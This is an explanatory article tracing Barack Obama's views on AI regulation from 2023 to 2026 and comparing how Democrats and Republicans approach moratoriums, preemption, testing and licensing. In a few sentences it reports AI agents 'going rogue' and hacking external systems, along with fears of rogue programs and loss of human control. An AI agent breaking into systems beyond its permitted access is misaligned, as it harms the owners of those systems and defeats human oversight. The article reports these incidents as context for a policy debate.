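# Obama's 2023 warning about privately developed AI, and how Democrats and Republicans differ on regulating it

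## The dispute, its terms and the Democratic record before AI

In September 2026 former president Barack Obama urged Democrats to campaign on a plan for artificial intelligence (AI) safety in that autumn's congressional elections. Days later Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that the United States "cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI" because the country would lose its edge to China.

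Fortune's *While Barack Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) quoted Obama's advice from a transcript that his office released. Johnson's remark of September 15 appears in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The two men did not quite contradict each other. In the passage that Fortune quoted, Obama asked for a safety plan and did not mention a halt. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports that Johnson told NBC "we have to put up some guardrails" two days before he ruled out a moratorium. Politicians of both parties use "guardrails" for limits on AI in general, and Johnson named no particular rule.

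The dispute is over how much control a democratic government should have over a technology that private companies are building. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, spend heavily to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Obama has warned about this arrangement since 2023. Democratic leaders generally want binding federal rules, and some on the party's left want to stop AI development or the construction that supports it. Republican leaders mostly want the companies to regulate themselves, though several Republican senators disagree. Roll Call found that neither party was united behind a bill as of mid-September 2026.

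### Three meanings of "moratorium"

Much of the confusion comes from one word, which American politicians apply to three unrelated policies.

A development pause would stop companies from building more capable AI models, either for a set time or until they met some condition. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who caucuses with the Democrats, wants AI chief executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control." Axios put those words to nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), and none embraced the idea.

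Under a state-law moratorium, the federal government would forbid states to pass or enforce their own AI laws for a number of years. AI development itself would continue, with fewer rules. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill in 2025, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, PBS reported in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

A data center moratorium halts construction of the large computing warehouses in which companies train and run their models. It can cover a county, a state or the whole country. New York has passed a one-year halt on the largest data centers. The best-known national proposal is a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced on March 25, 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It covers any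 site used to develop or run AI models at scale, as well as any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware tends to need. Nobody could build or upgrade such a site until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium.

That construction ban would not shut down existing data centers, so a company could keep training models on the computers it already has. In its announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders nevertheless promised that the bill would slow AI development and "give democracy a chance to catch up." How much it would slow the leading companies depends on how badly they need new buildings, rather than better chips in the old ones or cheaper methods. In *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*,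 Nicol Turner Lee and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, object that construction bans do nothing about the conduct of AI companies.

A politician can oppose one of these policies and support another without any inconsistency:

- Johnson rejects a development pause. In June 2025 the Speaker defended the state-law moratorium, telling The Daily Signal that 50 states "hyperregulating" AI would harm national security.
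- Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, promised in 2025 to do everything possible to kill the state-law moratorium, as recorded in NOTUS's *Hawley Says He'll 'Do Everything I Can to Kill' the AI Provision*. In November 2026 Hawley became the first Republican senator to call for a data center moratorium, according to Merino (2026), in *In first for a GOP senator, Hawley calls for data center moratorium*.
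- Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, dismissed a data center moratorium as "idiocy" in March 2026, in an interview for Axios' *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"* (2026). By September Warner was asking the Senate to require safety testing before companies release new models, as Belmore (2026), in *Warner says AI safety can't wait*, reported.

Ocasio-Cortez leads the data center bill in the House, but when Axios asked whether she also supported Sanders' call to halt AI, her chief of staff declined to comment. Support for a ban on data center construction, even from the bill's sponsor, is therefore poor evidence of support for a pause in AI development.

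### What Congress, the president and the states can do

Congress has the widest powers. It can make rules that bind every AI company in the country, set penalties for breaking them and fund an agency to enforce them. But both houses must pass the same text, most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president can veto the result. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house.

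Congress can also override state law, which is called preemption. This power rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where a federal statute or regulation explicitly overrides state law, from implied preemption, where courts infer an intent to override it from the federal law's structure and purpose, for instance because nobody could obey both laws.

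The rules that would replace state laws matter as much as the override itself. A bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to publish frameworks explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. The 2025 moratorium included no such requirement, and an analyst named Hall told News From The States that its novelty was its "complete lack of any regulatory structure" to replace state law. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption where the federal standard is too weak.

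Unless Congress preempts them, states can write their own rules on product safety, privacy, consumer protection and the use of AI in hiring or lending. They and their local governments also control most decisions about land, which is how New York could halt data centers without federal approval. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 550 AI bills across 45 states and Puerto Rico in 2025, while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a center-right think tank, put the number pending that year above 1,000, presumably because the two defined AI bills differently. Only a minority of bills in any statehouse become law.

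A president who cannot get a bill through Congress can issue an executive order, a binding instruction to federal agencies. No statute gives presidents a general power to issue these orders, but Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, explains that the authority is accepted as an inherent part of the office and that an order's legal effect varies with the circumstances. In practice a president can tell agencies what to buy, study or enforce, but needs existing law to impose a new duty on a private company. Later presidents can also revoke an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* follows one dispute, over the notices about union rights that federal contractors must post. Bill Clinton revoked a predecessor's order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009, within days of taking office.

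Presidents can also ask companies for voluntary commitments, which are promises to the government with no legal penalty for breaking them. They are quick to arrange, but companies can drop them when they become inconvenient. Politicians who support such promises sometimes try to make them law. Everett (2026) reported in *Britt: Congress should turn Trump's data center pledge into law* that Katie Britt, a Republican senator from Alabama, wants Congress to do this with President Donald Trump's data center pledge.

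A binding rule might require independent testing, in which people who do not work for the company evaluate a model's safety. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have a bill that would require the Energy Department to test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of human control. A testing law can require only that the results be published, or it can forbid the release of a model that fails. Politicians who call for "testing" often don't say which they mean.

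Licensing goes further by requiring a company to get the government's permission before it trains or releases a model. The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill is partly a licensing bill, despite its title. One of its conditions for letting construction resume is a law under which the federal government would "review and approve" AI products before release. A company could still train a dangerous model without approval and keep it in-house. A bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would instead require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns.

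### The internet laws of 1996 to 1998

Democrats have not always favored strict rules for new technology. When the commercial internet arrived, under President Clinton and a Republican Congress, the two parties agreed that the government should mostly leave it unregulated.

The first product of that agreement was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Clinton signed in February 1996 as part of a larger telecommunications law. In 1995 a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable as a publisher for an anonymous user's defamatory message because it moderated its boards. An earlier decision had spared CompuServe, a rival that did not review what users posted, so the safest course for an online company was to moderate nothing. Representatives Chris Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote Section 230 to reverse that incentive.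 It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else has posted, and it protects services that remove material in good faith. The immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property, and has never covered what a company writes itself. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state laws, an early case of express preemption for the internet.

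In July 1997 the Clinton administration made the same attitude general policy in its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, an effort headed by the presidential adviser Ira Magaziner. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. The other four were that governments should avoid undue restrictions, keep any necessary law predictable and minimal, recognize that the internet was unlike older media, and treat online commerce as global. On privacy, the administration preferred codes of conduct that industry would write and enforce, but it left open the possibility of legislation if they failed.

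The Internet Tax Freedom Act, also from Cox and Wyden, followed in October 1998. It was a three-year moratorium that barred states and localities from imposing new taxes on internet access and from singling out online commerce for tax or taxing it twice. States that already taxed access could continue. The Act is the closest precedent for the state-law moratorium that Republicans proposed for AI in 2025, and a Democratic president signed it. It was much narrower, though, because it restricted only taxes and left states free to regulate the internet in other ways. Congress extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016, under Obama.

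### The White House reports of 2016

Obama's administration was the first to publish a considered view of AI policy, and it stayed close to the Clinton approach. In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy across agencies, issued *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, with 23 recommendations. The council noted that commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at the time. It advised agencies that regulated products using AI, such as cars and aircraft, to check whether existing rules covered the new risks and adapt them where they did not.

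The council also recommended that the government pay for basic research, hire technical experts and open up public data. It said agencies that used AI to make important decisions about people should check that the systems were effective and fair. It wanted the government to watch for milestones in AI's progress and companies to keep the government informed of them, but none of the recommendations were binding on companies.

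The council was relaxed about the most extreme risks. It agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI able to match people across the full range of mental tasks was at least decades away. It therefore concluded that worries about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in most tasks, should have little effect on policy at the time, beyond some long-term research. That judgment has proved a poor guide to the politics. Phifer reported that within ten years the four biggest AI labs were endorsing slower development.

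The second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, appeared in December 2016, a month before Obama left office, and dealt with jobs. The White House economists expected automation to affect low-paid workers most, estimating that it threatened 83 percent of jobs paying under $20 an hour, compared with 4 percent of those paying over $40. They recommended investing in AI for its benefits, training Americans for the work it would create, and supporting those who lost out, with measures such as stronger unemployment insurance and a higher minimum wage. These remedies were familiar Democratic labor policy, and none of them restricted the technology.

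Obama described the thinking in an interview with *Wired* that October. He said that early in a technology's life "a thousand flowers should bloom" and government should regulate lightly, then become more involved as the technology matured.

### The 2022 Stanford speech

By April 2022 Obama thought that social media had moved past that stage. In a speech at Stanford University on disinformation and democracy, he acknowledged that he might never have become president without sites such as Facebook, and regretted not having appreciated how susceptible Americans had become to lies and conspiracy theories. He described himself as close to an absolutist on free speech, so his main complaint was that the products' design promoted inflammatory material because it held people's attention, and that people outside the companies could find out little about that design.

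Obama wanted regulators to be able to examine how platforms worked. He compared them to meat inspectors, since a meatpacker may keep its methods secret from the public but must show them to the inspector. He backed a bipartisan bill to give outside researchers access to platform data. He doubted that Congress should repeal Section 230 outright, but suggested that it consider reforms and hold platforms to a higher standard of care for the advertising they carried. He also described deepfakes, realistic fabricated recordings that AI had begun to make easy to produce, as a growing danger.

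Obama gave the speech before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and he was mainly discussing platforms. But inspection by outsiders, with trade secrets protected, is close to the independent testing that Democrats later proposed for frontier models.

### Two lessons from one history

Many Democrats have concluded that rules for social media came too late. Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on AI in May 2023 by saying that Congress had failed to meet the moment on social media and must not repeat the mistake. In March 2026, Ocasio-Cortez likewise presented the data center bill as learning from the lack of regulation during the internet's rise, according to Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026). By the time of Obama's Stanford speech, Congress had passed no general privacy law and had narrowed Section 230 only once, in 2018,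 for sites that facilitate sex trafficking.

Others consider the same years a success. Thierer, who argued in the book *Permissionless Innovation* that people should be free by default to try new technologies, welcomed the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws because it would give the AI market "time to grow," as quoted in R Street Institute's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation*. The legal scholar Anupam Chander made the strongest historical case in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014). He compared the United States with Europe and parts of Asia, where internet companies faced heavier liability and stricter privacy rules, and attributed much of American companies' greater success to American law. Johnson drew on the same tradition in September 2026 when he asked the country to handle AI as it had handled earlier technologies.

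Neither lesson fits the 1990s very well. Congress did regulate the internet early, but not always well. The Communications Decency Act, which contains Section 230, also made it a crime to send "indecent" material to minors online, and the Supreme Court struck down that part in 1997 as a violation of free speech. Congress was also less restrained than admirers of its approach suggest. The spending law that carried the Internet Tax Freedom Act included the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and the internet still grew. American companies had other advantages, including plentiful venture capital and decades of federal research money, and a comparison between countries cannot easily separate the effects of those advantages from the effects of the law.

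The possible consequences of waiting also differ. A legislature can still regulate social media ten years late, although people are harmed in the meantime. Those who fear losing control of advanced AI believe that waiting too long to regulate it may be a mistake that cannot be corrected. If they are right, the 1990s are a weak guide, whichever lesson one takes from them. The case for restraint is stronger if their fear is mistaken.

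### Who held the White House and Congress, 2021 to 2027

- January 2021 to January 2023: Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president. Democrats held the House, and held an evenly split Senate through the tie-breaking vote of Vice President Kamala Harris.
- January 2023 to January 2025: Biden remained president and Democrats kept the Senate. Republicans held the House, with Johnson as Speaker from October 2023.
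- January 2025 to January 2027: Republicans have held both houses, and Trump has been president since January 20, 2025. John Thune of South Dakota leads the Senate majority.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections. Hawley's call for a data center moratorium came the following week, in a list of things for Senate Republicans to do before they lose their majority, as Newsweek reported in *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).
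- January 2027: Democrats take control of the House and Senate. Trump remains president, with the power to veto their bills, until January 2029.

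## What Obama said about AI in private hands, 2023 to 2026

Obama's warning that AI in private hands "can be dangerous" dates from September 2026, not 2023. In 2023, when a Democrat was president, he made the milder request that democracies be "a little more intentional" about technology that comes mainly from private companies. The two remarks are easy to confuse because the reasoning behind them is largely the same, but the policies he wanted changed. In 2023 he wanted companies to disclose their safety tests and let outsiders check them. By December 2026 he wanted federal inspectors to examine AI products before release.

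### A week of statements in 2023

Obama's main 2023 statements on AI appeared within about a week. On October 30, he welcomed the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that day. Santa Cruz Works' *Obama on Biden's Executive Order* reproduces his written statement. Hours after the signing, he recorded an interview for *Decoder*, the podcast of Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology site The Verge. Tepper's *Former President Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet* (2023) listed the interview in a daily policy digest on November 7. AIPressRoom's *Barack Obama on AI, free speech, and the future of the internet* has the full transcript.

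Accounts of the setting differ. *Obama Foundation Democracy Forum features AI discussion*, from IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, places the conversation at a conference that Obama's foundation held that week. Patel, who was there, says in his introduction that it took place in Obama's Washington offices.

On November 3 Obama posted a reading list called "What I'm Reading on the Rise of Artificial Intelligence." It included "Zero Trust AI Governance," a framework that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, wrote with the AI Now Institute and Accountable Tech (EPIC, 2023). The framework would have governments enforce existing laws vigorously and adopt clear, simple rules, and would require companies to prove, at every stage of a system's life, that the system was not harmful. Obama described the list as a range of viewpoints, so he was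 not necessarily endorsing any of them. The burden of proof in EPIC's framework went well beyond anything he proposed himself that year.

Obama helped shape the executive order he praised. *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (Landers and Barr, 2023) cites aides who said he had met AI executives and pressed them on bias, discrimination and national security. He also discussed regulation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and talked about AI with Biden over lunch in June. Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, called Obama's advice "critical." *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach* (Washington Examiner, 2023) reports that Obama noticed the advances in AI tools in 2022 and raised them with Biden, who asked him to work with the administration. His praise for the order is therefore good evidence of what he wanted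 in 2023, but it isn't an independent assessment.

### The argument for oversight

When Patel asked how he approached the subject, Obama started with social media. He had watched it change American life during his last years in office, and concluded that a technology could do enormous good and still cause unintended harm. He thought democracies therefore needed to be more deliberate about the rules they set for whatever private companies produced next. He was blunter in the written statement, where he wrote that a small group of people had made most of the decisions about social media with almost no oversight, and that much of the damage had happened before anyone understood it.

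AI was coming from the same industry, and sooner than Obama had expected. He recalled that in 2016 people thought AI was promising but suspected that its arrival was being "overhyped." By 2023, even the developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were finding that the technology was moving faster than they had imagined.

He then argued that government did not have to wait for something to go wrong, because it could already foresee some of the risks. Somebody in a basement might use a powerful model to develop a new variant of smallpox. A non-state group might use one to break into critical infrastructure. AI might enter children's lives in ways that nobody intended, as social media had. An engineered virus could kill millions, while the harm to children would be gradual and hard to measure, but Obama grouped these risks together because each was foreseeable.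 In the written statement he added that the less dramatic problems, such as the erosion of a shared basis of facts, could be far more common.

Obama also raised what researchers call the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI systems do what their developers intend. He worried that "rogue programs" might hack into the financial system. In September 2026, Reuters' *Obama voices caution on AI, urges Democrats to tackle it, NYT says* (2026) reported that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, had done something similar by going rogue and hacking external systems.

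Obama thought existing laws might be enough for some uses of AI, such as medicine, but he wanted new rules for frontier models. He said companies should disclose their safety procedures and tests, and someone independent should verify that the safeguards worked. He said the companies had admitted to him that their testing might not yet be good enough. He thought any rules would have to change quickly because the models did, and that government would need people who understood the models. He asked listeners with technical skills to consider a period of public service and told them where to apply.

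The proposal left much unresolved. Outside checks can establish whether a company ran the tests it claims to have run, but they cannot improve the tests, which Obama himself considered doubtful in 2023. Flexible rules also give regulators a lot of discretion and leave companies less sure of what the law will require next year. Most importantly, he did not say what should happen when a model failed, and he named no agency, penalty or power to block a release. He expected people to ask where the order's "teeth" were, and answered that the order was only a beginning and that the work would take another two to five years.

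Obama told Patel that he opposed any attempt to stop AI, or "put the genie back in the bottle," citing possible breakthroughs in medicine, individual tutoring for children in remote places, and help with energy and greenhouse gases. He wanted guardrails, meaning the disclosure and verification just described.

### Large companies, jobs and speech

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been touring the world's capitals asking for regulation, and Patel asked whether established AI companies simply wanted to cement their position. Obama agreed that the suspicion was reasonable. Programmers had long shared their code openly, and rules that only large companies could afford to follow might shut out everyone else. But he had found, for the first time, "some genuine humility" in his conversations with technology leaders about what they were building. One of them, whom he described as sober by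 the standards of the industry, had compared AI to electricity. Obama thought these leaders had a commercial reason to want rules, since a disaster could ruin the business for all of them.

This addresses motives, but the charge also concerns effects. A rule can keep small competitors out even if everyone who asked for it was sincere. If independent testing costs several million dollars a model, for instance, a university laboratory probably can't afford it, though Google can. Obama said that rules should let everybody compete, but he did not explain how small companies or open-source developers would meet the requirements. One common answer is to apply the rules only to the most expensive models, which fits his proposal fairly well, since he addressed his demands to "frontier companies."

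He was less sure what to do about jobs. He asked what would happen once AI could do 10 percent of existing jobs better than people, and acknowledged "a little bit of naiveté" about retraining during his own presidency. People had then treated learning to code as the way out of poverty, but now AI might code better than all but the best programmers. This departed from his administration's December 2016 report, which had relied heavily on training. He offered ideas for discussion instead. Society might pay more for work that AI could not do, such as nursing, teaching and childcare, or shorten the working week and share out jobs. It might also need new ways to provide health care and pensions if more people worked as independent contractors.

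Copyright worried Obama much less. Authors and artists were suing AI companies for training models on their work, and he expected the courts and regulators to find ways to compensate them. He said the lawsuits might delay the models for a while but would be a "speed bump" in the long run. He admitted that he and Michelle Obama could be relaxed about it because they had already sold a lot of books.

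On speech, Obama was cautious about giving the government power. He again called himself close to a First Amendment absolutist and said that free speech should be the default even on social media. He wanted strong protection for people who make satirical deepfake videos of a former president, but not for people who make deepfakes to bully a 13-year-old girl. He had not decided whether the law should hold the user, the company that made the tool or the platform that spread the result responsible. When Patel raised the prospect of social media feeds full of AI-generated material, Obama disliked the idea but doubted that government could regulate it well. He hoped instead for competitors that showed people something they did not already believe.

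In the interview, Obama gave his most basic reason for thinking the public should have a say in private technology. Patel had mentioned *Red Lion*, a 1969 case in which the Supreme Court let the government require broadcasters to cover public issues fairly, partly because the airwaves were a scarce public resource. The internet does not use public airwaves, and Obama accepted that regulators would need "a different kind of hook." But he thought public ownership of the airwaves had always been a way of saying that broadcasting affected everybody, so everybody should have some say in how it worked, while companies could still make money from it.

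As a political principle, that clearly covers AI, but it doesn't determine which laws the Constitution allows Congress to pass. A law requiring a company to test whether its model can help someone build a virus probably faces fewer First Amendment problems than a law about what a chatbot may say about politics. Obama's proposals for frontier models were mostly of the first kind.

### The airbag as a test of the argument

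Obama also claimed that good rules help business. Shoppers buy food more readily when they trust that it won't poison them, he said, and companies then compete while meeting the safety standard. He gave airbags as an example. Some people had predicted that they would kill the automobile, he said, but manufacturers learned how to fit them, costs fell and everybody was better off.

Carmakers did resist airbags, and for a long time they succeeded. In 1970 federal regulators ordered them to protect people in a crash without relying on them to fasten a belt, and airbags were the obvious way to do it. The next year Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of the Ford Motor Company complained about safety rules to President Richard Nixon at the White House, in a meeting recorded by his taping system. Regulators postponed the requirement repeatedly. General Motors offered airbags as an option in the mid-1970s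 and sold only about 10,000 cars with them. Ronald Reagan's administration cancelled the requirement in 1981, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it had not justified the cancellation. In 1984 the Transportation Department brought back a version that carmakers could also meet with automatic seat belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags specifically, in all new cars from the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later. By then Iacocca had moved to Chrysler and was selling cars with airbags as standard equipment.

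Early airbags also killed people. The federal crash test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man at up to 30 miles an hour, so carmakers fitted bags forceful enough to stop him. In a minor collision, these bags could kill a child or small adult sitting too close. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates car safety, attributes more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to airbags that inflated in low-speed crashes. A large share of the dead were children, and nearly nine in ten of the deaths involved vehicles built before 1998. The agency allowed weaker bags from 1997 and later required tests with dummies the size of small women and children. It estimates that frontal airbags saved 50,457 lives from 1987 to 2017.

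These figures support Obama's main point, since the requirement saved far more people than it killed and the car industry survived. They support his stronger claim, that standards can speed up innovation, less well, because more than twenty years passed between the first order and the act of Congress. The regulator's own test had also encouraged the dangerous design, but the agency was able to study the deaths and correct its mistake, which is a good argument for the flexible rules he wanted. It could do so because each failure killed one or two people, and nobody could count on learning about an engineered smallpox virus that way.

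### From the interview to the roundtables

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. In his farewell address five days earlier, Biden had warned of a "tech-industrial complex" that could endanger the country. His warning was close to Obama's concern about private power.

In 2025, Obama's remarks about AI were mainly about work. He said at Hamilton College in New York in April that the more advanced models could already code better than 60 to 70 percent of programmers, and that much routine programming work would disappear. In May he shared articles about AI and employment on X and urged the public to start discussing how to get the technology's benefits and limit its harms.

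Obama gave a fuller account at two roundtables with members of his foundation's leadership programs, one of them with the 2025–26 European group. The Obama Foundation's *President Obama calls for public oversight of AI, warns of disruption ahead* describes both. Oyungoo Enkhbold, who runs a free online platform that teaches people in Mongolia and Central Asia about AI, asked how democratic leaders could use AI without turning it against their own citizens. Obama replied that AI would be "very disruptive," even more than social media, and that programmers in Silicon Valley were already losing jobs to it.

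He also made an argument he had not made to Patel. He said government had helped pay for earlier technological revolutions, including the internet, and so had some influence over them. It lacked that position in AI, which was very expensive to develop and controlled by private companies, so he thought it needed a "public regulatory structure" to steer the technology. He wanted this structure to prevent harms such as misinformation and deepfakes, and to push companies toward things society needed, so that the gains did not go only to "a few wealthy corporations."

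Obama's contrast with the internet is fair for frontier models but not for AI as a whole, since federal agencies funded academic AI research for decades. His conclusion is also more ambitious than the one he reached in 2023. Steering the technology toward public needs requires an opinion about what companies ought to build, which checking their safety tests does not, and Obama did not say who would decide what those needs were. Regulation may also be a poor tool for steering technology, since governments have usually done so by funding it, as his example of the internet suggests.

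At the European roundtable a week later, Obama said he had not yet seen an effective regulatory framework. He advised people who worked on AI to agree on a short list of public issues: job losses, safeguards for AI agents, and watermarks that distinguish real material from fabrications. But he thought the most important task for the moment was to educate the public. He said people already sensed that AI might take their jobs and change how their children learned, and nobody was organizing a conversation about these changes in a way they could trust.

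### September 2026

At a private fundraiser with House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries on September 10, 2026, Obama said AI was "moving very fast in private hands" and could be dangerous "if we don't get on top of it." Reuters took the quotations from a September 13 New York Times report, which used a partial transcript from Obama's office. Obama did not recommend taking AI out of private hands.

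Obama said that if Democrats won the House and Jeffries became Speaker, they should create a framework for "a very public conversation" about AI. Democrats won the House in November, so that advice now applies. He also told the party's 2028 presidential candidates to make AI one of their central issues and to have a clear plan for its safety and economic effects. According to Fortune, the plan should cover how children would be protected, where jobs would be lost and how government would respond.

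Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. On Saturday, September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow its work on more capable models. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, publicly agreed. Obama had spoken two days before Amodei, so he was not simply following the chief executives.

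Obama responded on September 14 in a statement on X, calling the agreement to slow down "a good and necessary first step" (Gil, 2026, *Barack Obama: 'I'm Not a Doomer'*). He disagreed with both the accelerationists, who expect AI to produce a utopia, and the "doomers," who think it will inevitably destroy humanity. He wrote that the outcome depended on choices people were making now, and that the industry should not make them alone. He asked Washington for "concrete proposals, laws and regulations" on safety, jobs, children and the sharing of AI's benefits, and wanted the United States to lead in setting global safety standards.

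Free Press Journal's *Obama Backs AI Safety Laws, Warns Of 'Potential Catastrophe' Without Regulation* quoted a sharper passage from the same statement: "Voluntary standards made by a handful of tech companies won't be enough." The newspaper reported that many readers took this as a criticism of Trump, whose administration had set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to advanced models. Obama also restated his earlier view that the technology can't be reversed. "We can't stuff AI back in a box," he wrote, but people could still decide together how companies developed it and how everyone used it.

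This was the closest Obama had come to supporting a slowdown, but it fell short of supporting a development pause. He welcomed a slowdown that the companies had announced themselves, without asking Congress to make it binding or saying what should happen if one of them abandoned it. That omission is awkward given his own point about voluntary standards, because the slowdown was also voluntary.

Obama used the statement to promote Project Blueprint, a new effort to bring AI leaders and Democratic lawmakers together on policy. SV Angel, a venture capital firm founded by the Democratic donor Ron Conway, had announced the project that day. Jay Carney, Obama's former White House press secretary, was to lead it. Lawmakers who know little about AI do need to talk to people who build it, as Obama did in 2023. But SV Angel invests in technology companies, so it has an interest in what those lawmakers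 decide, and Obama argued in the same statement that the industry should not decide alone.

Other leading Democrats took similar positions. Former vice president Kamala Harris called the same day for a federal body to oversee AI and test it independently. Pete Buttigieg, Biden's transportation secretary, had called on television for government safeguards the day before.

### The December interview

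Obama was much more specific in an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, published on December 9, 2026. *The one thing Obama says 2028 Democrats can't ignore* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he said the incoming Democratic Congress should produce a "smart, tough, serious regulatory plan" for AI. He added that no Democrat should run for president without a serious plan for how AI would be "constrained and controlled and democratized."

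Obama suggested placing federal inspectors at AI companies and creating a "gateway" before new products reached the market, so that inspectors could "objectively verify" that the products were safe. In his 2022 speech at Stanford, he had compared regulators of social media to meat inspectors.

The word "gateway" suggests licensing as well as independent testing, because a gateway that nobody can close would serve little purpose. Like the approval rule in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, the gateway would apply to a model's release, not its training. Inspectors working inside the companies might see a powerful model early, but they could do little about it unless the law also gave them authority before release.

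Verifying that a product "is in fact safe" would also be hard. Tests can show that a model will help with a dangerous task, but they can't rule out every way a user might misuse it. For any gateway to work, Congress would have to say how much remaining risk is acceptable, as regulators do with medicines, and Obama has not suggested a level.

He also thought that fear of losing control of AI might lead the United States and China to agree on basic safety measures. He said a deal would not be perfect, but that Americans underestimated how much the two countries' interests overlapped. Republicans often cite competition with China as a reason not to restrain American companies, but if Obama is right, both countries could accept some restraint without either falling behind. Whether China would agree to such measures and keep to them remains uncertain.

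Two of his other suggestions would affect whether any of this could happen. He wanted to end the filibuster, the source of the Senate's 60-vote requirement. Democrats could then pass an AI law through the Senate with a simple majority, although Trump could veto it and a later Republican majority could repeal it just as easily. He also wanted to rebuild the civil service. His inspectors would need to understand frontier models as well as their builders do, and the companies can pay people with that knowledge far more than the government does.

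### What stayed the same and what hardened

Much of Obama's position changed little between 2023 and 2026. He still expected large benefits from AI, wanted someone other than the companies to check their work, and thought government needed more technical experts. He also returned to the same metaphor. In 2023 he had argued against putting the genie back in the bottle, and in December 2026 he told Klein that the genie was "a little bit out of the bottle," which he gave as a reason for Democrats to develop plans quickly.

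Obama's list of dangers did not grow much. In 2023 he already worried about extreme risks such as homemade smallpox and programs breaking into banks. The biggest change was in how much he was prepared to require. In his October 2023 statement he praised the Biden administration for "securing voluntary commitments from leading companies," and asked Congress only to fund the work that Biden's order had begun. In September 2026 he dismissed voluntary standards as inadequate and asked for laws. The independent check of 2023 became a federal inspection that products would have to pass, which brought him closer to the EPIC framework on his old reading list. On diplomacy, the 2023 statement mentioned a summit in Britain and work with the G7, a group of rich democracies. By December 2026 he was talking about negotiations with China.

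Obama's language may have become tougher for several reasons. The order he had helped write was no longer in force, AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems, and the heads of the leading companies were themselves asking to slow down. His political situation had also changed. In 2023 he was defending a Democratic president's policy, while in September 2026 he was advising an opposition party before an election. It is hard to say how much of the tougher language came from the risks and how much from the campaign, but the December proposals came after the election, which suggests that the campaign was not the only reason.

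### Obama's critics

Gil thought Obama was trying to "have it both ways" in the September statement by rejecting both optimists and pessimists. This is a little unfair, because someone can consistently believe that AI might go very well or very badly and that policy will help decide which. The complaint is stronger when applied to what the statement left out. Obama called for laws without describing any, and so avoided questions that divide Democrats, such as whether government should be able to stop a release. His December answer was more useful because people could object to it.

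Greg Sargent of *The New Republic*, a liberal magazine, criticized the party from another direction in *The Real Reason Obama's Harsh Warning to Dems About AI Is So Unnerving*. Sargent (2026) argued that most Democrats had more or less the right position on AI, but that their arguments were "way too narrow" to convey what was at stake. Obama's advice at the fundraiser is partly open to the same criticism. His suggested pitch covered safety, children and displaced workers, all of which a candidate can explain to voters in a few minutes, and it did not dwell on the possibility of catastrophe. His case about private power is broader because it concerns who decides how a society changes. He has made that case more fully on podcasts and to foundation audiences than in the lines he recommended to candidates.

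Conservatives objected to control itself. Welborn (2026), in *Hmmm: 'Serious Safety Concerns.' Obama Calls for AI Regulations* on the conservative site Hot Air, commented in one sentence on the September statement that AI was exactly the sort of thing Democrats would want to control. Trump, who posted several times that day about an "AI Hoax," blamed it on "the Radical Left" and compared it to concern about global warming. In these remarks, neither addressed whether independent testing would work, or acknowledged that some of the loudest warnings had come from inside the companies.

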